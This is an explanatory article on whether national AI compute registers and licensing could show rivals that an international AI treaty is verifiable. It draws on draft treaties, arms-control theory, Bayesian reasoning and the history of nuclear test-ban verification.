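# Domestic AI governance infrastructure as a proof of concept for treaty verification

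## What the claim says and who makes it

Domestic AI governance infrastructure is the set of offices, records and technical checks that a government uses to track AI development on its own territory. It usually includes a register of data centres that hold large numbers of AI chips, a licence requirement for very large training runs, and a system for tracking chips from factory to user. Governments have domestic reasons to want it, such as public safety. Some advocates of an international agreement on AI also see it as a proof of concept for verifying that governments comply with such an agreement.

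A proof of concept is a working demonstration, at limited scale, that something can be done. A national system for governing AI could serve as one for treaty verification. Suppose the United States requires every owner of more than a thousand advanced chips to register them, no company begins a training run above a set size without a permit, and officials know where nearly every such chip in the country is. Arms-control advisers in Beijing, who had assumed that nobody could police a treaty limiting AI, watch the American system run for two years, conclude that such a treaty could be policed, and become more willing to negotiate. China could equally well build the system while the United States watches.

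The argument matters because rivals are unlikely to sign an agreement they cannot check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether they can be verified. Verification here means judging whether another state is keeping an agreement, and monitoring means collecting the information on which that judgement rests. In July 2026, by the count of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development. A government that takes the letter seriously has to decide what to do first, and it can act without a rival's consent only at home.

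### Compute, FLOP and the case for watching chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, a count of the single arithmetic operations that the computers perform. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and its GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. (The abbreviations stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

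A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. It is a proxy for what a system can do, which is what governments care about. As Belfield points out, developers often discover what a system can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then a rule about training comes too late.

Developers also need data and algorithms, but both are information, which anyone can copy and which takes up no space an inspector could find. Chips are expensive physical objects that come from very few sources. MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft treaty notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods.) Belfield counts one to three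 companies at many steps of this supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. The most advanced AI chips are also roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule about them would leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

Large concentrations of chips are also hard to hide. One H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit, draws 700 watts, according to the full text of the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city, and even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed such sites.

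All this holds only while powerful AI needs a great deal of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run one twenty-seventh the size would produce the same capability after three years. The cut-off for a register that covers every worrying cluster today would have to keep falling, eventually to the level of consumer computers. MIRI proposes restricting research too, and its draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers for this because research has no physical objects to count.

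### Four steps

The case of Washington and Beijing runs together four propositions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

1. The measure works at home. The register contains nearly all the large clusters, and companies do not start large runs without a licence.
2. It would work against a state that wants to cheat. A company that hides chips has to fear the police. A government that hides chips commands them.
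3. Other states can see that it works. They need some access to the evidence, and the home government may refuse it, because access that proves compliance can also reveal what an adversary could exploit.
4. Seeing it makes them more willing to agree. A rival might accept every technical point and still prefer to race.

They also need different kinds of evidence. A few years of operating records can show whether a register works at home. Those records are weak evidence of whether it would catch a state that cheats, because nobody with a state's resources was trying to beat it during those years. Scher and colleagues, for example, think firmware that reports a chip's location would help against smugglers and other private evaders, but they do not expect it to hold against a determined government. Finding out whether rivals can see the system, and whether they care, requires evidence about the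 rivals, however well the system is run at home.

Advocates often say that a treaty could be "monitored and enforced", but a national system demonstrates the two to very different degrees. At home a government has courts, fines and, in Belfield's proposal, the power to stop a company that breaks the rules from building up the large concentration of advanced chips needed for a frontier training run. No authority has such powers over states. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, for which they turn to export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action. They recall that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons despite sanctions. Monitoring had not failed, since everybody knew about the weapons programme. So a country that enforces its licences perfectly against its own companies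 has shown something about monitoring but almost nothing about enforcement between states.

Hardware could narrow that gap. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that run only for a limited time or number of operations before they need new permission. Whoever issues the permissions can turn a model off by withholding them. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which two rivals could each shut down the other's clusters. A government could try such devices on its own territory, and the trial would be relevant to enforcement. However, the MIRI draft leaves this mutual shutdown mechanism out of its text and lists it only as an option for parties who worry about withdrawal.

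### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan by the campaign group ControlAI, is the clearest example of putting national action first. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately adopt institutions, laws and policies aimed at keeping anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions. Phase 2 turns to the science of building powerful AI that people can control.

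In its summary of the plan, ControlAI explains why Phase 0 comes before Phase 1. The national measures are meant to stop the dangerous work at once, and the international institutions are meant to keep those measures from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or rogue development. A reader could infer that Phase 0 would also serve as a proof of concept for a treaty, since several countries would have licensing systems to show one another by the time diplomats met, but the summary does not give that as a reason for the order.

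The licensing regime in ControlAI's plan would also make the demonstration harder to transfer. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique that draws on Chinese technology regulation, financial oversight and energy policy, observes that the regime depends on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". China's one-party system does not offer that. If American licensing works because the American regulator is independent, Chinese officials can learn little from its success about licensing in China, and American officials can learn even less about whether they could rely on a Chinese licence. A supporter can reply that a treaty need not rely on anyone's regulator. That reply works for the MIRI draft, in which American and Chinese inspectors both have to approve a monitored run on site. It works less well for *A Narrow Path*, which relies heavily on national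 regulators.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes four institutions that build on one another, starting with domestic regulation. Companies would notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and in time they might need approval in advance. They would report on their security, and auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on how the chips are used. One technique is a cryptographic challenge, a puzzle that the auditor sends to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Regulators could also block the release of a model that fails its safety tests.

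On top of this, an International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules, check compliance with them and, in its last phase, try out audits and inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would then reserve the most advanced chips for states that comply. It would start with a chip registry, which in its minimal form would need reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), and later add random audits and security features on the chips themselves. The remaining institution is a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies to train the largest models.

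In Belfield's account, the domestic rules are meant to assure the home government that no company is carrying out an unsafe or secret training run on its territory. Other states join the agency and the chip agreement largely because they want chips. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes China.

Belfield argues that partners in the joint project would have to tell each other when a run starts, how long it lasts and how much compute it uses, and that these routines would produce evidence that "could also reassure adversaries". A purely national project, Belfield adds, could more easily hide the start of a run. This is close to the full proof-of-concept argument, but the evidence is persuasive because partners would notice a lie, and a register that a single government runs for itself has no such partners. Belfield's reasoning therefore favours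 a demonstration by several countries and counts somewhat against one by a single country.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft is the most detailed and the strictest of the three. It would bind a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and additional training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which exceeds the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and supervision. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility.

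The figure of 16 is based on how long a cluster would need to reach a threshold, which is the threshold divided by the combined speed of the cluster's chips. The draft's figures imply that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a forbidden run, and 100,000 would need under three hours. The draft's deadlines for authorities correspond to these times.

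| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

The largest clusters could break the rule within a day of the agreement taking effect. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before then, so the treaty would first need some kind of national register. That register may not persuade anyone that the treaty can be verified, and the thresholds are one reason. Belfield, writing a year earlier, took 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for national rules. A country that supervises runs of that size well has not shown that it can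 find runs a hundred times smaller, where the draft treaty's prohibition begins, or ten thousand times smaller, where its monitoring begins.

An appendix lists what governments could do today. Chip tracking is listed under preparation for an international agreement, along with research on tamper-resistant chips, hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and advice not to build covert data centres. A separate list of domestic measures covers information-sharing between AI companies and officials, a government team to assess models, central coordination of strategy, and plans for responding to incidents. It doesn't include a licence or a register. The programme's stated purpose is to lay foundations, and none of its measures depend on a rival observing them.

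A further appendix sketches six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and both countries begin to track chips and make limited declarations of what they find. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and warn each other of major training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test methods for verifying chip use. The agreement takes effect in the fourth, and the last two cover preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely. National tracking comes early in this scenario, but both countries begin it after a joint declaration, rather than one going first to persuade the other.

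The draft even contains an argument against the idea. Replying to the suggestion that owners could voluntarily submit their chips for monitoring, Scher and colleagues write that the "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips", and that the United States will assume the same of China. The objection applies equally to a national register, because even an accurate list of declared chips doesn't show whether a country has undeclared ones, which are what a rival worries about. Elsewhere they write that states may voluntarily disclose large facilities before the agreement "to build mutual confidence". They probably mean that disclosure helps a little but cannot be enough, which would make the two passages compatible.

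The appendix on locating chips gives the proof-of-concept argument better support. It rates each method separately for finding chips at home and for checking another state's count. Mandatory reporting and sales records are rated very useful for both tasks, at least for clusters of a thousand chips or more. A country that builds those two systems is therefore building something that foreign verifiers would want to use. Interviews with data-centre staff, however, drop from very useful to somewhat useful when a foreign body conducts them, and sting operations against smugglers drop out altogether. Monitoring power consumption is rated more useful for checking another state's count than for finding chips at home.

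### Other reasons for starting at home

The proof-of-concept argument is hard to find stated explicitly in these plans, though their order suggests it and parts of it appear in Belfield's joint project and MIRI's bilateral tests. More recent proposals that begin with domestic rules mostly give other reasons for doing so. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) recommends domestic regulation that later expands into international coordination, partly because slower American progress would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to imitate and weaker algorithms to steal. In Aguirre's example in *Keep the Future Human*, the United States halts runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, sets up licensing, and tells other countries that it may lift the halt if they do not follow. This puts bargaining pressure on other governments, and it could work even if they learned nothing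 about verification from the American licences.

Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with the proof of concept. One is that national measures build skills and institutions that a treaty would need. MIRI's recommendations for today, which include recruiting monitoring experts and paying for pilot verification using satellite data, fit this claim, as does much of Belfield's domestic regime. The other is that early work makes a later agreement easier to reach. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that near-term research and state policy can improve the prospects for agreement by reducing costs and security concerns. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre, which could serve either purpose and might also be shown to visitors.

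The proof-of-concept claim, unlike the two weaker claims, depends on other states seeing the infrastructure. If a government built its register and trained its inspectors without any other state finding out, it would still have the inspectors when negotiations opened and would have paid some of the costs in advance, so both weaker claims could be true. The proof-of-concept claim would be false, because no rival would have seen anything that could change its mind.

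## What theory says a demonstration at home can prove to a rival

How much a rival should learn from high compliance with a national register depends on why companies comply. This would apply, for example, if Chinese officials found that nearly every American company had reported its chips.

At home, officials backed by the courts can demand sales records, question staff under oath and search warehouses. A state checking another state has only the access the other government grants, its own spies, and what arms-control specialists call national technical means, such as satellites and other remote sensors.

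The Institute for Progress (IFP) observed in 2026 that domestic enforcement of AI rules may need no new technology, because the threat of legal action may suffice. But it expects that a reliable international agreement today would require measures like large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. This difference is a problem for the proof-of-concept argument. If American companies register their chips because they fear prosecution, a complete register is mainly evidence that American courts are effective, and Chinese officials who suspect Washington of cheating cannot take it to those courts. A government that gets compliance through legal threats also has little domestic reason to build the tools a treaty would need, such as devices that can show a distrustful rival what a chip has been doing. A successful domestic regime that relies on legal threats may therefore demonstrate less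 about verification than a more expensive one designed to work without courts.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Inspectors could in principle make up for the missing courts, but states seldom let them in. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, some 2.2% of world output, and rivals who limited their arms by agreement could settle their disputes on the same terms for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors learn more than whether a state complies. Someone who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, because a complying state can prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

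They formalise this in a model where state A monitors and state B may arm. In each period B can make a secret effort that costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the effort has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. When A relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can deter B from cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value that the deal adds compared with what follows its collapse, G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, since the deal ends if A detects the effort to arm or if the effort succeeds and A sees the new weapons. The right side is B's expected gain. The inequality sets a minimum value for τ, and Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises if B can arm faster or if the new weapons would matter more.

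If A's own intelligence raises τ to the floor, B need not admit inspectors. Otherwise B has to let them in, and τ then has a ceiling as well. Access raises τ, but it also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

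If access revealed nothing except compliance, the ceiling would disappear. In the model, the two sides would then always reach a deal, even if monitoring were imperfect and however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that A learns about B's conduct often relative to the time a secret effort needs, which might not be possible in a very fast AI race. Still, it suggests that demonstrating how little a monitoring system reveals beyond compliance could be as useful to a rival as demonstrating how well it detects cheating.

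Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for their variety, so we cannot infer from them how often the trade-off decides the outcome. But the Iraqi case shows how damaging the trade-off can be, since even a government with no banned weapons can find it too dangerous to prove that it has none. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

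The trade-off also differs between states. Inspectors learn little that outsiders could not have read if the press is free and civilian firms own the relevant sites, but they may learn a great deal if the government conceals a good deal and the military runs the sites. An American demonstration would thus take place where openness does the least harm. Even if inspectors could visit a commercial data centre in the United States without doing any, Chinese officials would still not know how much harm the same visit would do at a state-run site. Both sides would learn more from a demonstration in China, but the Chinese government has more to lose by holding one.

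### Where AI data centres fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) singles out two properties of a technology that help determine how much inspectors need to see and how much harm their access does. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. If it is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch violations. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and a technology with low integration is called "niche". If integration is high, an inspector who examines one use also learns about many others.

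They coded 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Niche | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Distinguishable** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 cases) | Inspectors may see too much, but states can manage this: warships, aircraft (16 cases) |
| **Indistinguishable** | Violations are hard to detect, but inspections can help: nuclear technology (6 cases) | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, space technology after 1970 (5 cases) |

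In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections but cannot accept what the inspections would reveal. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear technology is used in few other areas, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no security concerns beyond the civil nuclear programme. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

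Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, and that any sign of a system's purpose will be deep in the code, which neither armies nor companies will want to show. Their forecast is about AI systems and algorithms, whereas the proposals for registers and licences concern data centres. A large data centre is easy to recognise from outside, but it is harder to tell what it is being used for, because a training run that breaks a treaty uses the same chips in the same racks as one that doesn't. The building may also serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

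Where an AI treaty falls therefore depends on what it regulates. A limit on how many chips a country has, or a duty to declare large sites, resembles a limit on warships, because a rival can partly check compliance from outside. A limit on what the chips compute is much closer to the dead zone. So a working register at home should persuade a rival more than a working system of training licences, although licences are closer to what most of the proposed treaties would restrict. Even a register poses a security risk. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that armed forces that regard AI chips as a crucial part of their power will not want an adversary to know where all the chips are.

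The historical cases can't settle the matter because none of them is a limit on chips. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, along with the means of producing weapons. They say that most of the omitted technologies would have counted as both indistinguishable and integrated, and that states have never agreed to limit them. They attribute the lack of agreements partly to the small benefits of restraint, so it remains unclear what states would do if they thought the benefits were large.

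A technology can also leave the dead zone or enter it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By 1971 American intelligence could tell them apart, because the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. In the talks of the 1970s the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Satellites entered the dead zone once spacecraft could dock with other satellites, because an outside observer could no longer tell a repair vehicle from a weapon.

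A government could use national rules to push data centres in the direction that missiles took. It could require companies to keep the clusters that train large models apart from military and intelligence computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* includes keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among its best practices. Such a rule would help verification even if the rival learned nothing from watching it, because there would be fewer secrets near the chips for an inspector to find.

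### Separating compliance from secrets

In an August 2026 article in the security journal War on the Rocks, Daley turns the trade-off into a design requirement called "filterability". The data that shows whether a state complies must be separable from the state's secrets. The inspected state must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore whatever else they see.

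Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what passes over the network. The same answers could also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites serve national security, and how a leading company organises its training.

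Stripping down the data protects secrets less than one might expect, because even a series of bare reports that each run stayed under the limit can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, electricity use, hiring and publications, the reports can reveal much more, and the other side can store them and analyse them again with better AI in ten years. Daley's central claim is that progress in detecting violations can make secrets harder to protect, since the analysis that finds a forbidden run also finds secrets in harmless data. Governments also have to make a political choice about how much doubt to accept, as in 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Whether anybody can build a filter that works against a state remains, in Daley's word, "conjecture".

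A domestic regulator doesn't need the filter, because American officials can read a company's records in full and promise to keep them confidential, and the company has to accept this. A register built this way could be complete and accurate without showing a rival whether outsiders could check it safely.

Companies want to keep secrets from officials, and above all from competitors, so a government has some reason to collect less information. If its register told officials only whether a site had exceeded the limit, and that answer was verified, the government would be testing the part of verification that is decisive in Coe and Vaynman's model. *Verification for International AI Governance* reasons that tools good enough to reassure armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably protect commercial secrets too. Tools that satisfy companies would not necessarily reassure those agencies,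 because a small leak loses a company some business, while a ministry of defence may worry that it would help an enemy choose which buildings to bomb. Technical tools that limit disclosure are at various stages of testing, and even a finished tool would work only at sites that a monitor knows about.

### Hidden sites

Proving what goes on at a declared site is hard work but conceptually simple. If a state declares that a building holds 50,000 chips, inspectors can count them. But no such inspection can show that the state has no undeclared buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this an asymmetric burden of proof and applies it to national law. A state may be able to show its legal code and even its enforcement record, but it would have great difficulty showing that it was not secretly breaking its own laws.

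That is a serious problem for the proof of concept, because a domestic regime mostly produces laws and enforcement records. An American register would show that officials can find clusters that companies want to hide, but a rival could not tell from it whether the officials had hidden clusters of their own.

Verifiers can partly rule out hidden activity. They start from a country's declarations, which give them definite claims to test, and search separately for omissions. They can also count chips. If they know how many a country has bought and made, each chip they account for is one that cannot be in a secret site.

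If a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors account for 95% of them, 50,000 are missing. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the rate the MIRI draft implies, the missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days and one of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft's ban begins, in under six hours. An accounting that would satisfy most national regulators might therefore leave a rival very uneasy. The total is also uncertain if a state makes chips in secret, although money and engineers that go into known factories are not available for hidden ones.

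IFP would rely on intelligence agencies to resolve the remaining doubt, using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. Most of this work has little to do with registering companies, and it can fail for years. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme after the Gulf War until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel, as Coe and Vaynman recount. American analysts then overcorrected, concluding in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, almost entirely on presumption. They knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so finding nothing did not reassure them.

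### How far a rival should change its mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this reasoning precise. The effect of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if it is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

A rival thinks a monitoring scheme has a 30% chance of working against states. The other government tests the scheme on its own companies. The rival expects the scheme to pass this test 95% of the time if it would work against states, and 80% of the time even if it would not, because companies mostly obey the law. The chance that the scheme would work against states and passes the test is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The chance that it would not work but passes anyway is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. After a pass, the rival should therefore put the chance that the scheme would work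 against states at 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.56), or about 34%.

Suppose a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system, attacks the scheme with the resources of a state, and the rival expects a working scheme to survive 80% of the time and one that doesn't work to survive 20%.

| Test | Passes if the scheme works against states | Passes if it does not | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
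|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use on domestic companies | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| State-level red team | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |

The domestic test is a poor way for a government to persuade a rival, because a pass raises the rival's confidence by about four percentage points and a failure lowers it by twenty. Passes are much more common than failures, so the rival need not become more doubtful on average. But a government that advertises its register as a model for a treaty should expect a scandal about unregistered chips to count for more abroad than several quiet years.

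The same companies face the same courts every year, so the quiet years are not independent tests. Whatever makes the first quiet year weak evidence also makes the eighth weak. If the years were independent, about eight of them would provide as much evidence as one success against the red team.

The red team's figures depend on whether the rival trusts the team. IFP concedes that a mock contest can hardly reproduce what the best state attackers would do against a real agreement, and that US government involvement in developing verification technology might lower foreign confidence in it. If Chinese officials suspected that an American red team had held back, they might expect it to pass a bad scheme 60% of the time. A success would then raise their confidence from 30% to only about 36%, hardly more than the domestic test does. They would learn much more if they could choose the attackers or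 send their own.

### Koonin's objection and the case for partial evidence

Some sceptics doubt that better tests would help. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues that a country can regulate the use of AI within its borders but cannot enforce rules beyond them on the development of ever more capable systems. He complains that treating "regulating AI" as one project lets the success of the first kind of rule lend credibility to the second. On this view, domestic oversight can make companies within a jurisdiction transparent and accountable, but it is a mistake to treat it as a proof of concept for treaty verification, because it has no power over anyone outside that jurisdiction.

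He illustrates the point with a proposal to supervise AI companies as examiners supervise banks. Bank supervision works because banks are captive, since they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found its supervisors intolerable could move abroad, spread out its operations or release its models openly. Foreign states are not captive at all. Koonin adds that an international regime would restrain the wrong countries, because democracies would comply visibly, while closed states could treat compliance as optional if nobody could check it.

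The largest training runs need sites that draw as much power as a city, so Koonin goes too far in saying that AI development offers inspectors no facility to visit and no signature to detect, and that a credit card and a cloud account are enough. That may be true of modest models. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, even assuming that developers will be able to split training among small data centres and that algorithms will improve quickly. It agrees with Koonin that states cannot do so today.

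His point about interests is harder to answer. States have a strong military reason to break limits on AI, and Koonin expects it to grow. Daley, who is more hopeful about monitoring, concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead will not want to give its rival warning, however good the monitoring is. But interests can change for reasons that have little to do with verification. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. A tested system might be useful then, even if it had persuaded nobody before.

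Supporters can also reply that rivals have practical doubts, beyond whether a treaty would catch a cheating state. Chinese officials may wonder whether any ministry could keep such a register up to date, whether monitoring would slow down ordinary computing, and how much it would all cost. Running a domestic system can answer these questions, and the answers matter to a treaty. In Daley's test case, national law obliges companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat works from reports based on them. A country that already keeps such records has built one layer of that system. IFP wants a pilot data centre for a similar reason, because components that work in the laboratory can still be too expensive or awkward to run together.

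The Bayesian example can accommodate this reply if the same 30% comes from two doubts. Suppose the rival thinks it 60% likely that a government could run the scheme at a bearable cost and, if so, 50% likely that the scheme would also withstand a state's attempts to evade it. A domestic trial succeeds 95% of the time if the scheme is manageable and 10% of the time if it isn't. Success now raises the 30% to about 47%, a much larger gain than in the first example, because this rival had real doubts about whether the scheme could run at all. Further successes at home could never raise it past 50%, because they don't change the second probability.

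## Nuclear test bans: national detection research before agreement

The long history of nuclear test bans offers evidence on whether rivals revise their views after watching each other's trials. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but in 1963 they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but not underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all tests but has never entered into force. American research on detection preceded all three treaties and persuaded some audiences far more than others.

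### Rainier and the Conference of Experts

On 19 September 1957, American scientists exploded a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier under a mesa in Nevada. It was the first underground test to keep all its radioactive debris in the ground. The weapons laboratory at Livermore mainly wanted a way to test without fallout, but officials announced the test in advance so that seismic stations across the United States and Canada could try to record it, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event*.

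The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme and opposed a test ban, told the public that stations had detected Rainier no further than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 2,300 miles (3,700 km), the distance to a station in Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan record contains many signals of similar size from the same 24 hours. Around ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's. After detecting a signal, monitors therefore have to match it with signals from other stations to identify a single event, locate that event, and decide whether it was an earthquake. Rainier had also made their job harder by showing that a state could test without releasing the debris that revealed other explosions.

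In April 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised the US government that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel had recordings of only one underground explosion. Edward Teller, a weapons physicist who opposed a ban, objected that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion.

President Eisenhower wanted scientists from both sides to agree on a monitoring system before the diplomats met. Soviet leader Khrushchev first replied that a ban was a political matter, but then sent a delegation. At the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, the Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The experts recommended a British compromise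 of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. They expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, which would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year.

The experts distinguished explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should rise first at every station, while an earthquake should make it drop first at some of them. The Western experts refused to depend on stations staffed by the suspected country, because a technician could reverse the reading by switching a few wires. A government that keeps a compute register by itself could similarly falsify it.

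The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year and to open negotiations on 31 October. Khrushchev accepted the date. A joint finding that rested on a single underground explosion had helped to start formal talks, although Moscow had already announced a halt in March and public fear of fallout was putting pressure on all three governments. The experts had not settled the hardest question, which was when an unexplained event should lead to an inspection. Western delegates wanted an inspection every time, and Soviet delegates wanted a veto.

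### New data and less agreement

In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States carried out the Hardtack II series, which included seven or eight underground explosions (historians' counts differ). The results made the agreed network look much weaker. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials learned in late December that the signals were only about 60% as strong as Rainier had led them to expect. The experts' conclusions about five-kiloton explosions now seemed to hold only for explosions of about 20 kilotons. Stations would still detect most of the same explosions, but analysts would find it harder to tell them from earthquakes. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions.

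Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, then worked out how a cheating state could weaken the signal. If the device explodes in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock springs back without deforming permanently and passes on much less of the shock. RAND's Albert Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would resemble a one-kiloton one. RAND was in effect acting as a red team, and its success hurt the talks by lowering American confidence in the network and angering the Soviet delegates, who asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it.

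Decoupling later proved much harder in practice. Trials with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the theory but gave a decoupling factor below 300. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a nuclear explosion of only 100 tons, and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it, even though they did not need to keep the work secret.

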